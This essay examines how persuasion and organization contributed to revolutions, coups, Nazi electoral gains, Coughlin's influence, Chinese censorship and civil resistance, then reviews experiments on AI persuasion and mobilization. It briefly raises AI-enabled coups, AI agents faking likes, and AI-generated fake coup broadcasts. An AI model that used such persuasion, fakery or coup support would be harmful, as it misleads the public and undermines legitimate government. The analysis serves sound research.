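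These histories fit the theory, but they are weak tests of it. Hidden discontent is hard to measure before a revolution, and afterward people exaggerate how long they had opposed the old regime, so a historian can nearly always say that the discontent must have been there. Cases in which a potential trigger led to no revolution would be more informative, but historians are much less likely to write about them.

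### Common knowledge

Even if a message reaches everyone who secretly opposes the government, they may stay home because none of them can tell who else received it. Chwe (2001) illustrates this in *Rational Ritual* with two co-workers on a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the sidewalk shouts an invitation to have a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. Both hear the shout, but neither can see the other well enough to be sure the other heard it, so both stay on the bus.

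They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe argues that ceremonies, rallies and popular broadcasts are powerful because they create common knowledge. People at a rally hear the speech and see one another hearing it. This may be why censors tend to be hardest on public communication.

Some experimental evidence supports the difference. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015), an article on the website Good Authority, Chwe describes a study by Eric Arias in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. Arias tested an audio soap opera that opposed violence against women. It had a significant effect on people's attitudes when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, but not when they heard it at home on a CD player.

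The study covered one village and one program, and AI models do change people's attitudes in private conversation. The result matters more for actions that are dangerous or pointless to take alone. A private chatbot is worse placed than a village loudspeaker to convince people that others will join in. It can tell a user that a million others have agreed to march, but the user can't see them and will believe the claim only if he or she trusts the chatbot.

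Software can also coordinate people by collecting conditional promises. Chwe's article mentions Callisto, a reporting system for sexual assault that was then in development. A survivor could upload evidence, and the system would forward it to the authorities only if someone else named the same perpetrator. A protest group could similarly ask people to commit to a march on condition that 10,000 others did, and announce the march once enough people had committed. An AI agent could run such a list cheaply. Participants would have to trust that the operator was not the police and that the 10,000 other names belonged to real people.

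### Coups as coordination games

Military coups offer the most direct evidence that an announcement can transfer power. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on his dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each commander tries to end up on the side the other commanders choose. Earlier writers had treated it as a battle, won by the more capable force, or as an election among officers, won by the more popular side. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their own political beliefs had little to do with the side they took.

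An invented example shows how this could work. A commander gains 10 by backing the winner and loses 90 by backing the loser. Loyalty to the government is worth an additional L to the commander, whoever wins. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, then

value of backing the coup = 10p − 90(1 − p)

value of backing the government = 10(1 − p) − 90p + L

The two are equal when p = 0.5 + L/200. If L is 20, the commander changes sides once the coup seems more than 60% likely to succeed. Since every commander's decision affects p, the coup can succeed because commanders believe it already has.

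Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, a radio interview after the failed Turkish coup of 2016, Singh said that plotters should seize a main television or radio station, shut down the others and announce "we have already succeeded". A broadcast reaches all the commanders at once, and each knows that the rest are hearing it. Appearing on the state channel also shows that the plotters could get past its guards, which is some evidence of strength.

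Opponents of a coup can use the same method. In Singh's view, King Juan Carlos of Spain defeated a coup in 1981 by appearing on television in uniform to oppose it. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the coup plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament.

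### What the plotters already had

Everyone in these stories who swung an army with a message already had a position that made others listen. A general who announces a takeover has subordinates, weapons, a reputation among fellow officers, and soldiers who can get into the television station. Singh found that coups with higher-ranking leaders were more likely to succeed. He also says it helps for a general to appear in person, because viewers assume that nobody would take that risk without expecting to win. In Turkey, by contrast, the plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement.

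The audience for a coup broadcast is also organized. Each commander who changes sides brings a unit that is used to obeying orders, so the broadcast only has to redirect that obedience. A coup needs both communication and command, and an outsider with a persuasive message but no soldiers has only the first. AI-enabled coups, in which machines carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, would weaken the need for soldiers.

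Plotters can fail even when they have troops and a television studio. In December 2025 a small group of soldiers announced on state television in Benin that they had removed President Patrice Talon (Jamiu, 2025, *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power*). Loyal forces regained control the same day, with Nigerian air support and French intelligence assistance, according to International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025). CGTN (2025) reported that Nigerian fighter jets helped dislodge the plotters from the television station and a military camp. The announcement did not persuade enough of the army, and foreign governments could intervene without having to guess what Beninese officers would do.

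Critics of Singh have found similar cases. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messaging until loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Rabinowitz suggests that loyalty may come before messaging, since plotters can more easily reach a microphone and be believed when the government is unpopular. If so, the correlation between projecting control and winning overstates what the message contributes.

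Orbach objects that ideology sometimes determines which side officers take. German officers in July 1944 would not follow the plotters once they learned that Hitler was alive. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. In the invented example, these officers have a very large L, and a commander whose L exceeds 100 stays loyal even when the coup is certain to succeed. Orbach also notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, where loyalties may have been weaker.

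### When anyone can fake the signal

The plotters Singh describes could dominate the news because there were few channels to seize. In Turkey, the plotters took the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the public through CNN Türk, a private channel. Digital Journal reports that soldiers did not storm CNN Türk's premises until hours after the statement on state television. By then, crowds were confronting the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country must expect their rivals to keep addressing the public.

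Scholars disagree about whether social media can create common knowledge as broadcasters do. Chwe called Facebook and Twitter "prime common knowledge generators" in 2015, while Singh said in 2016 that Twitter spreads information well but "spreads it privately". Both could be right, since a million visible likes show users that many others have seen a post, while a personalized feed doesn't show them what others are seeing. But AI agents running fake accounts can manufacture likes.

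Generative AI makes the announcement easy to fake. In December 2025, an AI-generated news report of a coup in France drew more than 12 million views, according to Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025). An African president contacted Emmanuel Macron in alarm, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*. In July 2026, a fabricated screenshot showed Uganda's military chief announcing that he had overthrown his father, the president; allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) carried the correction. The same month, Indian government fact-checkers identified a video of the country's defense chief as AI-generated, Prokerala's *Jantar Mantar protests* (2026) reports. In the video, he seemed to say that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned over the beating of protesters.

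None of these fakes brought down a government. But they circulated where no troops were waiting to move, so we can infer little from them about the effect of a forgery released during a real coup.

Forgery should make announcements less persuasive as it spreads. Suppose a commander thinks before any announcement that a coup has a 30% chance of having real support. Plotters with support announce victory 90% of the time, and those without it manage to do so 10% of the time. After hearing an announcement, the commander should put the chance of real support at

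0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

If fakes are so easy to make that a victory announcement also appears in 80% of the cases without real support, the same calculation puts the probability of real support at about 33%. The announcement is then nearly useless as evidence, and a commander who needs 60% confidence to change sides no longer changes sides.

People who cannot trust a video will look for better evidence. They might phone an officer they have known for years, or send someone to see whose tanks are at the palace. Trusted networks and physical presence then become scarcer and more valuable, which favors whoever already has them, often but not always the incumbent. Singh says that plotters begin by creating uncertainty about who is in charge, and contradictory fakes could keep loyal units in their barracks while a small armed group acts. The same uncertainty mostly hurts unarmed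 protesters, because people stay home if they doubt that others will come.

### Toppling a government and holding one

A government can fall when enough people stop cooperating with it, whatever their reasons. In Iran, clerics, communists, industrialists and bazaar merchants marched against the Shah without agreeing on what should follow. But governing requires people to do many different things every day, such as collecting taxes, paying soldiers and enforcing rulings. One message cannot coordinate all of that, and people who answer a call to march have not agreed to obey later orders.

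Kuran's model leaves out this difficulty by assuming the opposition has a party with a fixed program, ready to take office. Where protesters have no such party, the military may step in, as IGCC warns. In Madagascar in 2025, a mass youth uprising led an elite army unit to oust President Andry Rajoelina and install one of its own, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, as leader, according to Qiraat African.

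People who think everyone accepts a new government tend to comply with it, so expectations can support it just as they supported the old one. But the new rulers know how quickly such support can vanish. Kuran thinks this is a major reason revolutionary governments repress even people who fought for them. Some who joined late privately preferred the old order, and others wanted a different revolution. Iran's new government closed the universities for two years while professors redesigned their courses, and it set up bodies to enforce conformity. It also executed or imprisoned thousands who had demonstrated against the Shah before victory seemed assured, which required police, courts and prisons.

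## Historical studies that separate persuasion from organization

Khomeini had both a message and people to organize the strikes, so we can't tell from the Iranian revolution how much each contributed. A few historians and social scientists have made more progress by finding places where one factor varied while the others stayed roughly the same. The rise of the Nazi Party is the best-studied case, because detailed records of its votes and members survive and because many people assume that Hitler's oratory brought him to power.

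### Hitler's speeches

The Nazi Party won less than 3% of the vote in the 1928 parliamentary election and more than 37% in July 1932. Hitler made 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted a ban on his speaking, and March 1933. Their combined attendance was at least 4.5 million. Many historians have inferred that the speeches won the votes. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested this by comparing places Hitler visited with places he did not.

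Selb and Munzert used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the Nazi vote rose from 18% to 32% in the counties Hitler visited, and from 20% to 34% in similar counties he did not visit. Both groups rose by 14 percentage points, so the visits apparently added nothing. This assumes that the vote would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the visits. To make that more plausible, they paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to receive a visit, judging by its population, past vote, distance from an airfield and several other features. They also left out counties just beyond the visited areas, in case the effect of a speech had spread there.

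Across 1,000 counties, most of the estimated effects of Hitler's campaign appearances on the Nazi vote were within one percentage point of zero. The clearest exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had restricted the campaign to six days and did not campaign, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. Hertie School's *Hitler’s campaign appearances had little effect on election results* estimates that these appearances gained him one to two percentage points nearby, but he still lost. The result suggests that persuasion works best when opponents do not respond and people vote before the effect fades, although Selb and Munzert found no clear sign of fading when they looked for it in the other elections.

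The comparison can only detect local effects. If Hitler's arguments reached the whole country through newspapers or the party's many local speakers, the party would have gained equally in visited and unvisited counties, and the estimate would be zero even if the arguments had won millions of votes. Selb and Munzert think this spread was limited, because most media were hostile to Hitler and the party's national newspaper had few readers. They could not rule out that the speeches brought in money and members. Each speech also added to the local party's existing campaign, so the study estimates the effect of one more speech, which may be much less than what the party would have lost without its main speaker.

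### Choirs, chess clubs and party members

Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) studied organization in *Bowling for Fascism*. They used old city directories to count 22,127 clubs in 229 German towns, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies, and compared the number of clubs per resident with a sample of Nazi Party membership cards. Where club density was one standard deviation higher, people joined the party at least 15% faster. The pattern also held for chess, hiking and music clubs alone, so it does not simply reflect the nationalism of veterans' associations.

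Towns with many clubs may have differed in other ways that helped the Nazis. Satyanath and colleagues controlled for population and for the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers, but the estimated effect of clubs fell by about half when they compared only towns in the same state. They argue that this test is too strict, because state governments had shaped club life in the nineteenth century. They also found that towns with more clubs in the 1860s had faster Nazi recruitment in the 1920s. The Nazis cannot have caused those earlier differences in club life, though the differences could still reflect some lasting feature of the towns.

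Clubs helped because party members already belonged to them. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had been in two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and recruited many new members through his clubs. This was probably common, since in the party's early years existing members attracted more recruits in towns with more clubs.

Club density also predicted the Nazi vote, mainly while the party was small. In 1928, a town with club density one standard deviation higher gave the Nazis 0.88 percentage points more of the vote, when their average in these towns was 3.4%. By March 1933, the difference was 1.4 points, when their average was 40%.

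The link between clubs and party membership depended heavily on the political setting. Outside Prussia, it was strong in states with unstable governments and absent in states with stable ones. In Prussia, which contained about half of the towns, it was weak and could have been due to chance. The same coalition of democratic parties governed Prussia from 1919 to 1932, and the Prussian interior ministry regularly banned Nazi and Communist demonstrations, forbade uniforms in public and stopped Hitler from speaking for long periods. Stable states may have differed from unstable ones in other ways too, but the clubs were much more useful to the Nazis where the authorities were weak, as political process theory would predict.

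### The Hamburg marches

On April 17 and 20, 1932, about 13,000 people took part in two Nazi marches through Hamburg. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the routes from police records and newspapers. They used the city's address book to calculate the share of households in each of 622 voting precincts living within 200 meters of a route. The Nazi vote rose by about one percentage point more in precincts where every household lived that close than in precincts where none did. The average rise across the city was 5.6 points. The additional gain was still there in March 1933.

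The party does not appear to have chosen streets where its support was already growing, since precincts near the routes had not been moving toward the Nazis any faster before the marches. Caprettini and colleagues also simulated 500 sets of alternative routes that favored the same kind of wide, central streets, and the effect of living near the real routes remained.

Precincts reacted to the marches in opposite ways, which the average does not show. The marches increased the number of precincts with high Nazi support, but they seem to have reduced the party's vote where it was weak. The precincts that moved toward the Nazis had more shopkeepers and white-collar workers, and those that moved away were more working-class.

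Some of the effect apparently spread by word of mouth. Caprettini and colleagues used deaths in the 1918 influenza epidemic to estimate which neighborhoods had close social ties, assuming that places where deaths rose and fell together had more contact with each other. Precincts with close ties to the march routes also swung toward the Nazis, and by November 1932 this indirect effect was about as important as the direct one. But influenza deaths are only a rough guide to friendships 14 years later. Neighborhoods with similar residents also had similar patterns of deaths, and similar people may have reacted alike to other events that year.

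A march requires organization and can also persuade the people who watch it. The party had to recruit the marchers, submit plans to the police and bring columns together from several starting points. The march seems to have changed how people voted without affecting how many voted. Caprettini and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that middle-class voters took the disciplined columns as evidence that the party could organize complex undertakings. If so, the march was persuasive because it showed discipline that an eloquent party with no members could only have claimed.

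The Hamburg result can be reconciled with the study of the speeches because the two studies measured areas of very different sizes. Selb and Munzert's counties had about 41,000 eligible voters on average, whereas a typical Hamburg precinct cast about 1,300 votes. A gain of one percentage point in a few streets would hardly show up in a county's results, especially if other streets moved the opposite way. Both effects are small compared with the party's rise in Hamburg, from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 33.7% in July 1932. The Depression and the weakness of the established parties probably explain far more of that rise than any speech or march.

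### From votes to office

The Nazi Party never won a majority in a free election, and its vote fell in November 1932. By December many observers thought the party would never govern. In late January 1933, conservative advisers convinced the aging President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler as chancellor. The final, decisive persuasion therefore came from a few people with access to the president.

The party's size gave those conservative advisers a reason to deal with it, because it had a private army as well as votes. Satyanath and colleagues point out that by 1932 there were so many Nazi storm troopers that a German army war game gave them a good chance of defeating the regular forces in a civil war.

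Control of the state then changed the effect of propaganda. Adena and colleagues (2015), whose work Selb and Munzert summarize, compared places with better and worse radio reception. They found that radio reduced support for the Nazis while their opponents ran it, and increased support soon after the party took it over in 1933. The technology and most of the listeners were the same, but the party now controlled the broadcasts.

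### Father Coughlin's radio audience

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, came closer than Hitler to being a persuader without a party. His radio program had an audience of 30 million a week in the 1930s, according to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021). Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 but was attacking him fiercely by 1936, and he helped found the Union Party to run against him.

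Wang measured Coughlin's influence using differences in radio reception caused by terrain, which had nothing to do with counties' politics. Hills could give two counties at the same distance from a transmitter different reception. Coughlin had no stations in the South. Elsewhere, a signal one standard deviation stronger reduced Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about 2.4 percentage points. Signal strength did not predict how counties had voted before 1936, and signals from stations that did not carry Coughlin had no comparable effect. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang estimated that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Typical estimates for news media are between 6% and 20%.

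A rough calculation shows what such a rate could achieve. Suppose a quarter of voters listened, and 60% of those listeners would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. Persuading 28% of that group would cost him

0.25 × 0.60 × 0.28 ≈ 4.2% of the vote

If all of them switched to the Republican candidate, Roosevelt's lead would shrink by about 8 points. He won by 24.

Coughlin could turn listeners against Roosevelt much more easily than he could get them to elect someone else. He had promised the Union Party's candidate, William Lemke, nine million votes, but Lemke received fewer than 900,000, about 2% of the total, and was not on the ballot in some states, including New York. Wang estimates that most of the votes Roosevelt lost because of Coughlin went to the Republicans, who already had a national organization and a realistic chance of winning.

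Coughlin's effect on the outcome also depended on how close the election was. Wang calculated what would have happened if every state had received a signal one standard deviation stronger. In 1936, only New Hampshire would have changed hands. In 1944, when the estimated effect was somewhat larger and the race much tighter, Roosevelt would have lost 13 more states and the presidency. The calculation illustrates the point but stretches the evidence, because it applies differences between counties to the whole country and assumes that Roosevelt's campaign would not have responded.

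Persuasion may also have helped organizations grow. Cities where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1939 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization. The data cover only one year and 54 cities with branches, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Coughlin's opponents silenced him without having to win the argument. CBS dropped his program in 1931, so he had to buy time from individual stations. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code against discussing controversial issues in sponsored programs, and by 1940 almost no station would sell him airtime. The federal government barred his newspaper from the mail in 1942. His superiors in the Church ordered him to choose between politics and the priesthood, and he went back to his parish.

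### What Chinese censors removed

An authoritarian government has good reason to learn which kinds of speech threaten it, and what it censors is a clue to what it has concluded. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected more than 11 million posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services in 2011. They saved the posts before censors could remove them and later checked which had disappeared.

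Chinese censors were no more likely to delete posts that harshly criticized the government and its leaders than posts that praised them. They concentrated instead on posts about events that might bring people together outside the state's control, and they removed supportive posts about such events along with critical ones. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, for instance, a rumor that iodized salt protected against radiation sent crowds to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Censors deleted posts about the rumor even though it was not an attack on the government.

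The three researchers published a follow-up experiment in 2014. They wrote posts of different kinds, submitted them at random to 100 Chinese sites, and again found that collective action predicted censorship but criticism did not. The experiment removes the worry that critical posts in the first study differed from the others in some way the researchers had missed.

Other researchers have questioned how general the pattern is. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, reanalyzed the 2011 data and argued that much of the surviving criticism concerned policies on which the government had asked for public comment. After they accounted for this, criticism did seem to attract censorship. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, also found that censors had left up millions of posts about protests, in a the set of 13.2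 billion posts from the microblogging service Sina Weibo. These posts helped predict where protests would happen, so the authorities may have preferred to watch some organizers rather than silence them.

China's policy also changed after most of these data were collected. In 2013 the authorities detained several bloggers with very large followings, and China's highest court ruled that a false and defamatory post could lead to prison if users shared it 500 times. Officials evidently worried about prominent persuaders as well, perhaps because anyone with millions of followers could call on them to protest.

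Chinese censors probably did treat potential collective action as more dangerous than most criticism, which is a weaker form of the original finding. They may have been wrong about the danger. If they were right, criticism may have been safe to tolerate only because the state suppressed independent organization so thoroughly. In that case, the same criticism might be much more threatening once people had another way to coordinate.

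### Gamson's 53 challengers

Most studies of movements begin with ones that became famous. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid this by randomly sampling 53 groups, many of them obscure, that had challenged established power in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group won new advantages for the people it represented, and whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for those people.

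| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | 20 | 5 |
| Opponents did not accept it | 6 | 22 |

Groups with a formal structure, centralized leadership and few internal splits did better. Those that wanted to replace their opponents, rather than win concessions from them, almost always failed. Gamson took the results as support for the view that organization matters, which he later defended against Piven and Cloward.

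In *The Weakness of Organization* (1980), Goldstone reanalyzed Gamson's data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Among groups that did not seek to replace their opponents, almost all eventually won something, whatever their structure. Goldstone connected the timing of their success to national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson objected to how Goldstone reclassified several outcomes. A later reanalysis by Frey, Dietz and Kalof (1992) found that groups were most likely to succeed if they avoided internal splits and did not seek to replace their opponents. This suggests that holding an organization together matters, but that its formal structure matters less.

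The sample is too small to settle the question. Sorting 53 groups by just three yes-or-no features produces eight categories averaging fewer than seven groups, so reclassifying a few outcomes can change the result. Gamson also had no measure of how persuasive the groups were or how many people agreed with them, since most were active before opinion polls existed. The data can help compare organization with opportunity, but they contain almost no information about persuasion.

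### Civil resistance since 1900

The largest body of evidence on challengers comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and armed ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people can join a strike than a guerrilla army, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers and officials a government depends on.

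Chenoweth later found that almost every campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak had succeeded. That is far fewer people than majority support would require. But people are more willing to join when a government already looks weak, so weakness may have caused both the turnout and the victory. The figure therefore does not show that getting 3.5% of people into the streets would bring down any given government.

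Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded much less often since 2010 than in the 1990s, although online tools have made it easier to call people out to protest. Easier communication produced more campaigns, but Chenoweth's 2020 article also reported that average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. This pattern is compatible with Tufekci's account of networked protests that grow faster than their ability to make decisions.

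Online tools could also have lowered the success rate without weakening any movement. Suppose a country's activists used to start 10 well-organized campaigns in a decade and won 6. Online tools then let them start 10 more, which are poorly organized, and only 1 of these succeeds. The success rate falls from 60% to 35%, even though victories rise from 6 to 7. The data include only campaigns that attract a substantial number of participants, so tools that help weak movements reach that threshold would lower the average.

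Neither explanation accounts for the decline in armed movements' success. Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, reports that armed movements are also less successful now than at any time in the past 125 years, and that movements with more limited aims, such as labor and environmental campaigns, are losing more often too. Chenoweth thinks governments have learned how to defeat challengers and now help one another do so. They train soldiers to regard protesters as foreign agents, pay their inner circle in advance, and split the security services so that one unit's defection does not spread. They also jail selected activists instead of shooting into crowds, which could provoke sympathy for the protesters.

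Some governments use protesters' own communication channels against them. After Myanmar's 2021 military coup, the authorities blocked Facebook to prevent people from organizing. When the regime had done something horrific to an activist, it restored access so that the news would frighten people, then blocked it again. The protesters had widespread support, but the military controlled when they could talk to one another.

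If Chenoweth is right, governments have become better at keeping the loyalty of the soldiers, officials and business leaders they rely on. Winning over more of the public may then help a challenger less than it did in the 1980s, because fewer of these people will defect. The data fit this account but don't prove it, since there is no comparison group of governments that didn't learn to do this.

### Reasoning from these cases to AI

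Even the best of these studies can examine only what historians and officials recorded. Gamson's sample avoids the bias toward famous groups, but it includes only groups, and the civil resistance data include only campaigns that had already mobilized people. A brilliant persuader who never built an organization would be missing from both. We therefore cannot calculate how often persuasion without organization fails, although the absence of well-known successes suggests that it usually does.

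Where records exist, persuasion and organization tend to grow together. A popular speaker attracts members, whose dues pay for more speeches. Even Coughlin founded a membership organization, the National Union for Social Justice, in 1934. Studies that use chance differences in exposure, such as those created by hills and march routes, can separate the two, but only over a limited range. They estimate the effect of somewhat more persuasion in a society that already had parties, clubs and newspapers. The effect could be quite different where organization was scarcer or more plentiful.

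AI can also find out what is holding an individual listener back and answer it, in millions of conversations at once, which none of these people could do. Hitler gave one speech at a time to crowds averaging about 15,000. Coughlin read the same script to 30 million people and needed over 100 clerks just to process the more than 10,000 letters they sent him each day. The small effects of speeches and marches therefore do not set an upper limit on what AI might achieve.

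The closest historical parallel to those conversations may be the recruiting that Nazi Party members did in their clubs. Bernhard Rust, the party's regional leader in Hanover, called personal canvassing "the movement's most effective weapon" and told branch leaders to assign members to canvass their own relatives and colleagues. If clubs helped the party mainly by giving members many chances to tailor a conversation to one person, then AI could substitute for much of what the clubs did, and the study by Satyanath and colleagues is partly evidence for the power of persuasion.

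But clubs also provided people whom others already trusted. One party member recalled thinking the Nazis were criminals until he learned that a calm, quiet colleague he greatly respected was one of their local leaders. Nothing in his account suggests that the colleague had especially good arguments. The membership cards record when people joined and where they lived, but not whether they joined because of an argument or a friend.

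## Experiments on AI persuasion: beliefs, actions and how long effects last

Experiments can separate the effect of an argument from the influence of a friend who makes it. Researchers randomly assign strangers to talk with an AI system, talk with a human persuader, or chat about something unrelated. Any average difference between the groups afterward, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the conversation. Such experiments have found that one conversation with an AI system can change opinions considerably and prompt small political acts. But most paid people to take part in the conversation, and few checked how much of the effect remained months later.

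### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people recruited online talked with persuaders by text. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

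The human persuaders had strong incentives, and some had a lot of help. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which proposals everyone would argue about and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
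| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice and long careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters reread their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

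When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI models to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters' replies, the models' lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Without these limits, the models produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims the models made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants found the slower replies less enjoyable to read, but their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell almost twice as far as their ratings of enjoyment.

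This fits the mechanism proposed in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In its experiments, models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. However, a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than one instructed to use facts.

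Giving models details about a participant, such as the reasons for their initial opinion, increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. This counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by finding the one argument that suits each listener. It does not rule out an advantage from conversation itself, because a model can still respond to whatever a person types.

If the AI's lead comes from volume, it may shrink in settings that limit volume, such as spoken conversation, where both sides are limited by how fast people can talk and listen. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. Their persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the results are little evidence about how persuasive a trusted colleague would be. But even if an AI model only equals the very few champion debaters, it can hold a million conversations at once.

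### How quickly opinions drift back

In September 2026, five to ten months after the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals once more. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remaining effect that could easily be due to chance.

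Most of the loss probably happens early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% each month, only about 0.1 of the original 12.9 points would have been left after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points, which suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

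How much the decay matters depends on the decision a campaign wants to influence. Voters choose on a known date, so a campaign can schedule its conversations for the final week. A group that wants to protect a new law for ten years needs people to stay convinced, or at least to be easy to convince again. An AI system could repeat its conversations cheaply, but nobody has tested whether a tenth conversation persuades people as well as the first.

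### From agreement to action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues studied whether AI could also persuade people to act. They assigned each participant one of eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, and an AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade them to sign it. Signing required opening a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second.

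The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, close to zero. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so persuaded people could still be more likely to act. With only 15 versions, a true correlation of 0.5 could also produce a result like this one. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with.

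The information strategy ranked among the best for changing opinions but was the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points. People who already agree presumably need a reason to open the website now more than they need more facts about pigs.

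That would also explain why the AI mostly persuaded non-supporters but mobilized supporters. A check suggested that this pattern did not arise just because supporters already agreed as strongly as they could.

An invented example shows why this matters for mobilization. A city has 100,000 adults, of whom 60,000 support a petition, and 10% of supporters will sign it without prompting. A campaign can afford 40,000 AI conversations. If it talks to the 40,000 non-supporters and wins over 13% of them, it gains 5,200 supporters, of whom 520 sign at the same 10% rate. If it instead talks to 40,000 existing supporters and raises their signing rate by 13 percentage points, it gains 5,200 extra signatures. The second plan gains ten times as many signatures without changing anyone's opinion of the petition.

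Movements with wide but passive support therefore have the most to gain from AI that mobilizes people. The Dutch peace movement had this kind of support from most of the population. But a petition is unusually easy to mobilize people for, because a website can take 5,200 extra signatures without more staff, while 5,200 volunteers would need organizers.

### Costlier acts

In Olson's terms, a conversation has to give people a motive that outweighs the effort of acting, and signing a petition takes a minute or two. The experiments offer a few hints about what happens when acting takes more effort. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also gave participants a tedious task of clicking on the screen up to 100 times, with each click earning three pence for the organization. The AI conversations added 2.3 clicks on average, worth about seven pence. Part of that increase came from a single petition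 on child poverty, and without that petition the effect could have been chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. In the last of their experiments with professional persuaders, they gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. Some participants had first talked with an AI model, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The share of people who donated was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but donors also gave more after talking with the AI.

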